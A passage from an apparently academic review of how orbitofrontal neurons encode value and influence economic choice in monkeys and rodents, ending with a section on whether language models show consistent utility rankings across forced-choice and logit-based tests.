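The measured value of 0.513 falls between those given by the optimal readout and by equal weights. The agreement was closer in the shorter window, where equal weights with hysteresis gave 0.506 and the measured value was 0.507. The paper concludes that the data support the hypothesis that economic decisions are based primarily on offer value cells.

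The simulations show that a weak link between single neurons and the choice does not count against that hypothesis, but they are less persuasive as evidence for it. Their predictions range from 0.502 to 0.542, so many possible measurements would have fitted some version of the model. The measured mean is also statistically compatible with 0.5, the value expected if offer value cells had no relation to the choice. Conen calls the result a "plausibility argument", which seems right.

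By the same formula, a neuron can have a high choice probability without influencing the choice. If one neuron alone determines the choice, a second neuron with a weight of zero but a noise correlation of 0.5 with the first will have a choice probability of about 0.73. Feedback can produce a similar result, if a decision made elsewhere alters the activity of OFC neurons afterwards. In studies of visual judgement, researchers can vary the stimulus over time to estimate when the decision happens, which helps them separate activity that influences the decision from activity that the decision alters. That is harder with juice offers, which are fully visible as soon as they appear. In *Heads or tails* (Washington University School of Medicine, 2013), Padoa-Schioppa said he would like to bias decisions by manipulating specific groups of cells, an experiment that could test their influence directly.

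### Combining simultaneously recorded neurons

If each neuron carries only a little information about the choice, an experimenter can predict the choice better by combining many neurons. Roughly, if the neurons fluctuate independently and each has a choice probability of 0.513, an optimal observer would guess about 55% of near-indifference choices correctly with 28 neurons and 59% with 100. Shared fluctuations make the gain smaller. The neurons must also be recorded simultaneously, because the prediction depends on their combined activity on each trial.

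Vincent McGinty and Shira Lupkin ran this experiment at Rutgers University–Newark and published it in 2023 as *Behavioral read-out from population value signals in primate orbitofrontal cortex*. *Orbitofrontal high-gamma reflects spike-dissociable value and decision mechanisms* (Sharma, Lupkin and McGinty, 2024) describes the task in detail and reuses 28 sessions of the recordings, with 19,936 trials. Two monkeys chose between coloured symbols worth 1 to 5 drops of juice. Distracting shapes around each symbol made it hard to identify from the corner of the eye, so the monkey had to look directly at one symbol and then the other. It could look for as long as it liked. To choose, it lifted its hand from a central lever and then had about half a second to press a lever on the left or right, which discouraged it from changing its mind mid-movement.

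At least two different symbols stood for each amount of juice, so the experimenters could offer a monkey two different objects with the same reward. This is a cleaner way to create a near-indifference choice than offering two juices in the ratio at which the monkey seems to value them equally, since that ratio is an estimate. However, a monkey might still prefer one symbol for its colour, and a decoder that detected this steady preference would predict choices without detecting any fluctuation in value. The researchers replaced the symbols every one to five sessions, mainly to stop the monkeys from learning them too well.

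McGinty explained the analysis in Medical Xpress' *New insight on the role of the primate orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). He and Lupkin weighted each neuron by its sensitivity to value, then summed the weighted activity of all the recorded neurons on each trial to get a single estimate of the value that the population was signalling. They tested how well variation in this estimate explained the choices on equal-value trials. Because they derived the weights from the values of the offers and not from the choices, the decoder could not learn an unrelated signal that happens to accompany a decision.

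As in the earlier work, individual neurons were only weakly associated with choice. But the weighted sum was clearly related to it. When the population's value signal varied, so did the monkeys' choices between equal rewards. McGinty described the finding as one of the "key building blocks" for establishing that OFC neurons create the sense of value that guides behaviour. It is stronger evidence than the simulations because the relation between value signals and choices appears in the recordings themselves. But it is still a correlation, and a population signal, like a single neuron's activity, can correlate with choice without influencing it.

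Sharma and colleagues found further evidence that information about choice is spread over many cells. They compared multi-unit activity and high-gamma activity recorded on the same electrodes. Multi-unit activity is the combined spikes of several neurons near the electrode. High-gamma activity is the part of the local electrical field that oscillates between 50 and 150 times a second, and it reflects the inputs arriving at neurons as well as their spikes. High-gamma activity predicted choices better than spikes did on individual channels, but spikes predicted them better when a decoder combined all the channels in a session.

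In the same study, the average high-gamma signal rose with value, but the average effect of value on spiking was close to zero because increases on some channels offset decreases on others. Simply adding up the spikes would therefore discard most of the value signal, but a decoder can keep it by giving some channels positive weights and others negative weights.

### Value and choice patterns only partly overlap

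McGinty and Lupkin also looked for the pattern of activity across neurons that best distinguished one choice from the other, independently of the pattern that encoded value. The two patterns partly overlapped. The amount of juice at stake could account for only some of the activity related to choice.

An invented example with two neurons shows how this limits prediction. Suppose that an option's value changes only the firing of neuron 1, so a value decoder gives neuron 1 a weight of 1 and neuron 2 a weight of 0. The choice depends on 0.6 times the activity of neuron 1 plus 0.8 times the activity of neuron 2. An upward fluctuation in neuron 1 raises both the decoded value and the tendency to choose the option. An equal fluctuation in neuron 2 shifts the choice even further but leaves the decoded value unchanged. If the two neurons fluctuate independently and with equal variance, the decoded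 value has a correlation of 0.6 with the variable that determines the choice, and accounts for 36% of its variance. The other 64% comes from neuron 2, so even a perfect recording of the value signal would not recover it.

The remaining activity might represent value in a broader sense. McGinty pointed out that the task varied only the amount of juice, while an option's value can also depend on the probability of receiving it, the effort it takes and the delay before it arrives. Signals for these quantities might align with the rest of the choice pattern. Alternatively, some of the activity may represent the decision itself. Kimmel and colleagues found separate signals for the size of an offer and for the choice to accept it, so a value decoder probably misses part of what the OFC represents about a choice.

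### Values that alternate during a decision

The analyses so far reduce each trial to one number or a few, which would hide any change of mind during the trial. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, followed the value signal over the course of each trial. They first trained a decoder on trials in which the monkey saw a single picture with one of four values, so there was no doubt about which value the neurons were responding to. They then applied the decoder to trials with two pictures and identified which of the four values the activity most resembled in each 20 ms window.

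The neural population alternated between the state associated with one option and the state associated with the other, rather than settling on a blend of the two values. Decisions tended to be quick when the activity mostly represented the option that the monkey went on to choose, and slower when it moved back and forth between the two.

A noisy decoder would also jump between values, so the apparent alternation might be an artefact of reading so few spikes at a time. Rich and Wallis could check this because the pictures had four possible values, two of which were absent from any trial with two differently valued pictures. If the switches were only random errors, the decoder should have output the absent values about as often as the value of the picture the monkey rejected. They found that the activity represented the rejected picture's value more strongly than the absent values.

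Choice probabilities might also be low because the population alternates between representing one option and the other. A neuron's spike count over half a second mixes these periods together. How long each option is represented could matter more than the average firing rate.

Eye movements may help explain the switching. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues (2024) showed two monkeys one gamble on one side of a screen for 400 ms, left the screen blank for 600 ms, then did the same with a second gamble on the other side. During the blank periods, the monkeys often looked at the empty places where the gambles had been. The longer they looked at one place, the more likely they were to choose the gamble that had appeared there, even after the researchers accounted for its expected value, size and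 risk.

The team also recorded 248 OFC neurons. Their activity reflected the value of whichever gamble the monkey was looking at. This held even when the monkey looked at where a gamble had been shown earlier and had seen another gamble since. Fluctuations in this activity correlated with the coming choice after the team controlled for the subjective values of the offers. The team interprets this as the monkey recalling an option and re-evaluating it. Because gaze also predicts the choice to some extent, a neural decoder should be compared with a prediction from gaze as well as with chance.

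### Offers that appear one after the other

In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022) found that monkeys chose between juices less consistently when the juices were offered one after the other than when they were offered together. With sequential offers, the monkeys were also biased towards the second offer and towards the juice they generally preferred.

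In the OFC recordings, the lower consistency was associated with weaker offer value signals. The near-indifference test looks for the same relation between weaker value signals and more variable choices, but across single trials instead of two conditions. The same set of neurons was involved in both conditions. *Economic choices under simultaneous or sequential offers* (2022) reports that when the two kinds of trial were interleaved in one session, the cells fell into the same groups in both.

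Shi and colleagues found that the two biases and the loss of consistency emerged at different stages of the computation. A decoder that read only the initial value of each offer could therefore detect the weaker signals but miss a bias introduced later. It would then predict the wrong choice from correctly decoded values.

### A decoder trained on the choices themselves

McGinty and Lupkin fitted their decoder to values and tested it on choices. One can also train a decoder to predict the choice directly, letting it use any feature of the activity. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty did this in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025), with 23 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Their long-term aim is a brain implant that could detect what its user wants.

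The decoder was a small transformer, the same general type of neural network as a language model. For each trial, it received the spike counts of about 28 neurons in 12 steps of 50 ms, from 200 ms before the monkey looked at the second symbol until 400 ms after. It guessed whether the monkey would choose the first or second symbol viewed, and received a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The team calls the network a reinforcement learning agent. Because its guess on one trial did not affect the next trial, it was in effect learning to estimate how likely each guess was to be correct.

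The agent learned to predict choices almost perfectly on the trials used for training. Its accuracy on trials it had not seen was much lower, but still above chance at every difference in value, including zero. With extra training examples, made by adding small random changes to the recorded activity, it needed only about 126 real trials from a session to predict better than chance.

The agent seems to have relied on value. A linear regression could recover the values of both symbols, and the difference between them, from the agent's internal activity. The agent's predictions depended most on neural activity recorded more than 200 ms after the monkey looked at the second symbol, about when information on that symbol's value reaches the OFC. Rouse and colleagues infer from the equal-value trials that the agent can detect fluctuations in the monkey's subjective sense of value. That is plausible,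 but a steady preference for particular symbols could also contribute to the result. So could slow changes over a session, because the team randomly assigned trials to the training and test sets, which put neighbouring trials in both sets.

In another version, the team added a module that forecast upcoming neural activity so that the agent could make its prediction sooner. This worked only if the module's input also identified the symbols the monkey was looking at. Part of the improvement may therefore come from information about the offers, which would help on any trial where one reward is larger.

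The agent's errors on easy trials show most clearly how much remains unpredicted. When one symbol was worth far more than the other, the monkeys took the better one nearly 100% of the time, but the agent's accuracy was, on average, far below 100%. Someone who knew what the symbols were worth could have predicted these choices better by always naming the larger reward. The neural recordings have an advantage over this observer only when the rewards are equal or nearly equal, and on those trials the agent did better than chance but did not come close to predicting choices reliably.

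Much of the shortfall on easy trials must come from recording only 28 neurons, since the monkey's brain clearly had the information needed to choose correctly. The cause is harder to identify on equal-value trials. Some of the missing information may be in unrecorded OFC neurons, and some may come from influences that the offer value signal does not carry, such as the previous choice. Recording more neurons would reduce the first problem but not the second.

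## Does changing orbitofrontal activity change the choice?

Electrically stimulating the OFC changes monkeys' choices. Moderate currents bias choices between juices in a predictable direction, and other currents make choices more variable. The evidence from rodents is mixed. Silencing the OFC disrupted economic choices in mice and in one group of rats, but other rats chose normally without it. In a different task, the OFC's value signals seemed to support learning rather than choice.

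### Why stimulating the OFC is difficult

Newsome's laboratory showed in 1990 how to test whether neurons influence a decision. In the visual area it studied, neurons that respond to the same direction of motion are grouped in columns. A weak current in one column therefore biased monkeys towards reporting that column's direction. A stronger current, which spread to columns that respond to other directions, made their reports less accurate.

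The OFC has no such columns. Cells that track the value of grape juice are mixed with cells that track the value of apple juice, so a current from one electrode excites both groups. If both values rose equally, their difference would stay the same and so would the choice. Steering a language model avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how much to change every coordinate.

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa published two experiments that avoided the difficulty. Shi describes both in full in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices* (2021).

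### Raising both values by unequal amounts

One experiment used range adaptation, the tendency of offer value cells to spread their firing over the range of values in a session. Suppose that, in units of juice B, the value of A runs from 0 to 8 and the value of B from 0 to 4. If a current adds spikes equal to 5% of the firing range of both the A cells and the B cells, the effect is equivalent to adding 0.4 to the value of A and 0.2 to the value of B. If the monkey would give up one unit of A for 2 units of B without the current, it should now require 2.2. If the value of B had run from 0 to 12, the current would have added 0.6 to the value of B, and the monkey should have required only 1.8.

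In general, the predicted change in the relative value of A is

δρ = (δr / Δr) × (ΔV_A − ΔV_B)

where δr is the increase in firing, Δr is the full range of firing, and ΔV_A and ΔV_B are the ranges of the two values in units of B. The current should therefore favour the juice with the wider range. This assumes that extra spikes generally signal extra value. Some offer value cells fire less as value rises, but those that fire more outnumber them by about three to one.

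The team tested the prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. On roughly half the trials, chosen at random, they passed 50 microamps through the OFC for the one second that both offers were on the screen. Across sessions, the change in relative value correlated with the difference between the two ranges (r = 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other), which accounted for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the effect. The relation is modest, but a general disturbance of the brain would probably not favour one juice in some sessions and the other juice in others, depending on the amounts on offer.

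A confused monkey might, however, fall back on the juice it had chosen most often that day, which tended to be the juice with the wider range. The team therefore looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and the correlation was larger there than in the full set of sessions. In 33 cases they also ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts. The bias generally moved with the ranges, so neither the juices nor the electrode's position can explain it. Response times are also consistent with the current making both offers seem better, because monkeys normally respond faster when the option they choose is worth more, and they responded faster during stimulation.

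The current must have excited chosen juice and chosen value cells too. But chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges whichever juice the monkey takes. Exciting either group should not favour the juice with the wider range, so Shi attributes the bias to offer value cells. The bias is much better evidence that the brain uses offer value cells' signals than the weak correlations between single neurons and choices. Interpreting it still depends on knowing how each group adapts, since the electrode could not excite one group alone.

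### Disrupting valuation and comparison

In the other experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, each for half a second. The team passed a current of at least 100 μA, usually 125, through the OFC during the first offer in 29 sessions and during the second in 25. In both cases, choices shifted towards the offer that was not on the screen during stimulation. A strong current thus seems to interfere with how the monkey values the offer it is looking at.

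Shi suggests two ways this could happen. First, a strong current can trigger spikes that travel backwards along a neuron's fibre and cancel its natural spikes. Suppose the current takes over a quarter of the offer value cells while the monkey looks at an offer of A worth 6. The remaining cells signal only 4.5. The cells the current controls add the same false value to both juices, which doesn't affect the comparison, so the monkey now prefers an offer of B worth 5. Second, cells that are already firing fast because their juice is on the screen may respond less to the current, so the absent juice gains more value than the visible one.

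A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both. A strong current during the second offer also made choices more variable (p = 0.0025), whereas the same current during the first offer did not (p = 0.84). This suggests that the OFC takes part in comparing the offers as well as valuing them. But a current of 125 μA can reach nearby nerve fibres that connect other areas, so the comparison could have happened elsewhere.

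In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) addressed this doubt by using currents of only 5 to 15 μA, which should not spread beyond the OFC. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Choices again became more variable only with stimulation during the second offer. The relative value of the juices did not change. The monkeys did not respond more slowly or abandon more trials, as they might have if the current had distracted them. They also did not rely more on habits such as repeating the last choice or favouring one side. The researchers ruled out these explanations and concluded that the OFC contributes to comparing values.

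The effects vary with the current in an unexpected way:

| Current | Favours the juice with the wider range | Favours the offer not on the screen | Makes choices more variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 μA | No | No clear effect | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 μA | Weakly | No | No |
| 50 μA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 μA or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Choices became more variable at the weakest and strongest currents but not at those in between. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory interneurons, which reduce the activity of neighbouring cells, and that this disrupts the balance of excitation and inhibition needed for the comparison. Moderate currents would excite both excitatory and inhibitory cells and preserve the balance. This is plausible, but the behavioural data cannot confirm it. Recordings showing that interneurons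 respond in this way would strengthen the case that orbitofrontal cortex has a role in the comparison. The researchers also accept that other areas, including motor areas, may contribute to it.

The timing of the effect counts against some theories of choice. If a monkey decided by accepting or rejecting each offer in turn, or by adding up evidence for whichever offer it was attending to, disturbing the OFC during the first offer should also have made choices more variable.

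### Silencing the OFC in monkeys

Stimulation adds artificial activity, so it can show that OFC activity can influence a choice, but not that the choice depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers have to silence the area. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) did this with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*.

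Two monkeys chose between bars on a screen. A bar's brightness showed how many drops of liquid the monkey would get (1, 2 or 4), and its length showed how many short tasks it would have to complete first (also 1, 2 or 4). The monkeys' choices fitted a formula in which value falls exponentially with work:

V = R / e^(kD)

Here R is the number of drops, D is the number of tasks and k measures how much the monkey dislikes work or waiting. For one monkey k averaged 0.46, so four drops for four tasks had a value of 0.64 and one drop for one task had 0.63. The two offers were nearly equal in value although they differed in both reward and work.

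The monkeys saw the bars one at a time before choosing. While the second bar was on the screen, the difference between the two bars' values best described the firing of 56 of 256 OFC neurons. The team then injected muscimol at matching sites in both hemispheres, near where they had recorded value-related neurons. They compared the monkeys' choices with their choices after a saltwater injection the next day.

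With muscimol, both monkeys chose the less valuable option more often when the two options were close in value. They also took longer to choose. Setogawa and colleagues argue that the drug did not simply impair movement, because the delay depended on how close the values were, and a movement impairment should have slowed easy and hard choices alike. The OFC therefore seems to matter most for choices between options of similar value, and other brain areas may be enough for easy choices.

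The test included only four muscimol sessions per monkey. Muscimol also acted throughout each session, so the test can't separate the drug's effects on valuing the bars, remembering the first one, and comparing the two.

### Rats that choose normally without the OFC

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, adapted the juice task for rats. Two touchscreens showed symbols. A symbol's shape stood for a flavour of food pellet, such as banana or bacon, and its segments showed the number of pellets. The rats traded quantity against flavour much as monkeys do. The researchers used a virus to make neurons in the medial OFC produce halorhodopsin, a protein that inhibits a neuron when light reaches it. On half the trials, they used light to silence the area from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen.

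The laser did not change the rats' choices. In 50 sessions with six rats, the indifference point averaged 1.65 with the laser both on and off, and the experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. The choice curves were equally steep in both conditions, and the rats' preferences remained transitive across sets of three flavours.

Two checks suggest that the silencing worked despite the null result. In brain slices from three of the rats, light reduced the firing of neurons carrying the protein. When rats had to press a lever more times for each successive pellet, they gave up sooner with the medial OFC silenced. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral OFC in an otherwise identical choice experiment, also without effect, although that silencing did stop the rats from adjusting to a food's loss of value in another task.

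Gardner and colleagues conclude that several brain circuits can each support this kind of choice, at least in well-trained animals. They argue that the OFC becomes essential when an animal has to infer the value of something new or changed. This leaves open whether an intact rat uses its OFC to choose. If another circuit can take over immediately, silencing the OFC will have no visible effect even if the OFC normally contributes. The rat results also do not directly contradict the stimulation results in monkeys, because a signal can influence a choice without being necessary for it.

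### Values that serve learning

Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, present a more direct challenge. An animal can use an option's value to decide whether to choose it, or it can compare that value with the reward it receives and update its expectations. In most choice tasks, the same options serve both purposes. Miller and colleagues separated the two uses with a two-step task.

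A rat first chose between a left and a right port. Each choice led to one of two outcome ports on 80% of trials and to the other on 20%. The rat had to enter whichever outcome port lit up, where it received water with a probability of either 80% or 20%. The better outcome port changed without warning. The rat learned the values of the outcome ports, which it could not choose between, and used them to calculate the values of the choice ports. If it expected water with a probability of 0.7 at the left outcome port and 0.3 at the right one, the choice port that usually led left had a value of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other had a value of 0.38.

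The researchers recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters in the OFC of six rats. The value of the outcome port affected the firing of 36% of them. The difference in value between the choice ports affected at most 7%, and the value of the port the rat chose affected at most 13%.

They then silenced the OFC in nine rats at different times in the trial. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port weakened the influence of past rewards on the next choice, but silencing it after the rat left the port and before the next choice had no significant effect.

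The details of the impairment indicate which signal was lost. Suppose a rat values a port at 0.7, receives water there (counted as 1) and averages the two to get a new value of 0.85. The old value reflects earlier trials. If that signal is missing and the rat substitutes a general average of 0.5, the new value is 0.75, so the latest reward still has its full effect but earlier ones have none. Rats with a silenced OFC showed a milder form of this pattern. The latest outcome influenced their next choice as usual, while the two outcomes before it had less influence than normal. In simulations that instead weakened the values used for choosing, all past outcomes lost influence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the rat OFC sends expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

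Evidence from monkeys also supports a role in learning. Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis reported in 2020 that electrical stimulation timed to the OFC's theta rhythm, a slow oscillation in its electrical activity, blocked reward learning. The OFC could still have a role in choice as well.

### Rodents whose choices depend on the OFC

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, reports the opposite of what Gardner and colleagues found. Mice chose between water and sugar water, with odours indicating the type and amount of each. The researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, the presumed counterpart of the monkey's central OFC, by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. In all seven mice, choices became more variable, and the relative value of the two drinks rose in some sessions and fell in others. Most of the mice relied more on habits, such as licking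 one side or repeating their last choice. The same light had no effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein.

Gardner and colleagues found no sign of a similar effect, even though shifts in both directions can cancel in an average. Silencing did not make the choice curves shallower. It also did not increase how far preferences moved between laser-on and laser-off trials, which they measured regardless of direction.

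*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes a similar experiment in rats, which chose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. Patterns on a screen showed the flavour, and their size showed the amount. Silencing the ventrolateral OFC in 12 rats while they viewed the options made their choices less sensitive to the amounts. Their flavour preferences on those trials no longer correlated with their usual ones. When there was no choice to make, the same rats still responded faster to patterns that signalled more water, so they could evidently see the patterns and remember what they meant.

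The study also traced a route by which the OFC could affect behaviour. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper structure that receives fibres from the OFC, likewise made choices less sensitive to amount. So did silencing only the fibres from the OFC to this part of the striatum, whereas silencing those to the mediodorsal thalamus had no effect. A decoder could predict a rat's choice of the larger reward from OFC activity about 24 milliseconds earlier than from striatal activity, but it could predict a choice of the smaller reward about 45 milliseconds earlier from striatal activity. Flavour preferences persisted when the researchers silenced the striatum or the fibres from the OFC to it, so the OFC may influence those preferences by another route.

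### Why do the results conflict?

Silencing the OFC disrupted choices in one group of rats but not in another, so a difference between species can't be the whole explanation. Species may still matter for what the OFC signals. In both mice and rats, many OFC neurons track the value on one side or the side the animal will choose, while in monkeys they track the juice wherever it appears. Miller and colleagues also suggest that the rodent OFC may perform functions that primates divide between the OFC and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. They cite a study in which damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' ability to link rewards to choices, but damage to the OFC did not. Knudsen and Wallis's stimulation result complicates this division. The results may differ because stimulation disturbs connected areas, whereas permanent damage gives other areas time to compensate.

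Differences in brain area explain little of the conflict between the rat studies. Gardner's laboratory silenced both the medial and the lateral OFC without changing the rats' choices. The ventrolateral region in the striatum study may differ from the lateral region that Gardner's laboratory silenced, but no experiment has tested both regions in the same animals on the same task.

The task better explains Miller and colleagues' result. Their rats worked only for water, and the probability of getting it kept changing, so learning mattered on every trial. The monkeys in the stimulation experiments chose between different juices they already knew. Padoa-Schioppa has proposed that the OFC is needed specifically for choices between different goods. But Gardner's rats also chose between different flavours in different amounts, so this proposal cannot explain why they chose normally.

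Gardner and colleagues favour training as the explanation, and later work with the same kind of task, described by Miller and colleagues, supports them. In one experiment, rats ate one of the flavours before a session, which normally changes their preferences. In another, rats were first given a new pair of flavours, and they normally settle on a stable preference during that session. Silencing the OFC impaired both adjustments. But practice alone does not stop changes in the OFC from affecting choices, because the rats in the striatum study had also reached a set standard of performance before the researchers silenced their OFC, and the monkeys in the stimulation experiments had practised extensively.

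The method of silencing may also matter. Gardner and colleagues and Miller and colleagues used the same virus to put halorhodopsin into excitatory neurons. The mouse study excited inhibitory neurons, because this often shuts an area down more completely. Partial silencing might disrupt learning or persistence while leaving enough of the value signal for a familiar choice. The striatum study weakens this explanation somewhat, since silencing the OFC's fibres with a form of halorhodopsin was enough to impair choices.

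Miller and colleagues offer a way to reconcile many of the findings. The OFC might help an animal revise its plan by combining new information with what it already knows about its situation. In their task, this would happen after each reward and look like learning, while in a juice task it could happen when the offers appear and look like part of the choice. The idea also explains why silencing the OFC might have little effect on a rat that has already settled how to respond to each display. It would be easier to test if researchers could measure when an animal is revising its plan independently of the effects of silencing.

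## Do language models have a consistent ranking to recover?

Language models rank options largely consistently when the options differ clearly in value, but much less so when they are close. Larger models rarely make circular choices, and in a simple task a single utility function can account for most of a model's choices. When two options have similar values, the choice often depends on which one comes first, how the question is worded and whether the model may decline to choose. This matters for probes because researchers train them on utilities estimated from such choices.

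### Turning forced choices into utilities

For their two-way forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so they chose pairs adaptively. They fitted utilities to the answers from a random first batch, then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had been compared least often.

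The random utility model they used is the Thurstonian model, which gives the utility of outcome x a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5. The difference in means is 0.6, the square root is 1, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73, so x should win 73% of the time. If both variances were 0.1, the same difference in means would give 91%. The fitting procedure adjusts the mean and variance of every outcome until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

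This procedure returns a ranking even for a model that answers at random, so the team had to check whether the utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit. These predictions were steadily more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that the paper uses as its measure of scale. The paper reports testing 23 models in this experiment, 18 open and five proprietary, but its appendix lists 33. The proprietary models on that list are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The open models are from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families and have 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. All the listed models date from 2024 or earlier.

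The team also looked for preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

A low cycle rate is less impressive when the options are far apart. Even an agent that follows the Thurstonian formula exactly will produce some cycles. If three outcomes have means of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and variances of 0.5, its answers will form a cycle 13% of the time. If the means are 0, 2 and 4, they will do so about 0.05% of the time. In a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid impacts, many triples are easy to order. The result is therefore good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence about outcomes that are close together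 in the ranking.

The fitted utilities also correlated strongly across different presentations of the questions. The team questioned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B", and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. But a correlation across such varied outcomes can stay high even if similar outcomes change order, and the model still had to pick one of two options in every version.

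Models' choices about gambles provide some evidence that the spacing of the utilities is meaningful too. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Stauffer and colleagues assumed the two were equal when they used gambles to measure monkeys' utilities.

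### Reading utilities from a model's output scores

For a choice that takes only one token, researchers can sometimes read utilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the only possible answers are A and B, with logits u_A and u_B, the formula reduces to

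P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With a gap of 1 between the logits, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives the answer with the higher logit.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is equivalent to a random utility model that economists have used since the 1970s. That model adds a random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution and multiplied by τ, to each logit and chooses the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as softmax. The logits are the fixed part of the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. An economist studying people has to infer both from choices, whereas anyone running an open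 model can record the logits.

This equivalence holds for any model that uses softmax, even an untrained one, so it can't show that a model has preferences. Within a single prompt, the logits also form a transitive ranking simply because they are numbers. A test of consistency has to check whether the logit gap between two options stays the same when they swap places, when a third option is added or when the wording changes.

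The equivalence also limits how well a probe can predict a model's choices when it is nearly indifferent between the options. A model's activations, unlike a monkey's firing rates, do not vary between identical trials, so its one-token answers can vary only because the token is drawn at random after the model has finished computing. No probe could predict that draw better than the model's output probabilities do.

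### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and the standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token would be the choice. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They read the logits of the seven open models. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated choice probabilities by asking each question repeatedly. The models did not reason before answering.

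They ran six tests, on each of which a perfectly consistent model would score 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with one of the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.000 for all |
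| Transitivity | Prefers x to z if it prefers x to y and y to z | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, four of them a perfect 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Random answers to the third comparison would give 0.5. These results support Mazeika and colleagues' findings in a very different setting, where all the options were of the same kind. However, the researchers removed the effect of position before testing monotonicity, continuity, transitivity and independence, so the models' raw choices may be less orderly than the scores suggest.

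The reflexivity test, in which both portfolios are identical, shows how large the position effect can be. Llama 3.1 8B split its answers roughly 58 to 42 between the labels, the best score of the twelve models. GPT-4o scored 0.009, meaning it almost always gave the same letter for a given pair. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide a choice between options that differ slightly.

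The independence scores show that the strength of a preference depends on the other options. If a model favours x over y by three to one, and adding a useless third option makes it favour them equally, it scores 0.5 on that comparison. The lowest average, 0.122 for Gemma 4, corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. The order of a probe's target utilities is therefore more reliable than their spacing, so pairwise accuracy is a safer measure than the correlation r.

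A simple utility function described the choices well. It gives a portfolio the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For the open models, this function accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps after correction for position. The fit was looser for the proprietary models. Every model was averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

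Yet a model's β could change with the layout of the prompt. For Ministral 3 8B, it was 0.0114 with the standard wording and 0.0043 when the same information appeared in a compact list. For example, the model might have to choose between a safe portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a risky one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. According to the fitted functions, it would choose the safe portfolio 62% of the time with the standard wording and 47% of the time with the compact list, so the change in layout would reverse its preference, although the preference is weak in both cases.

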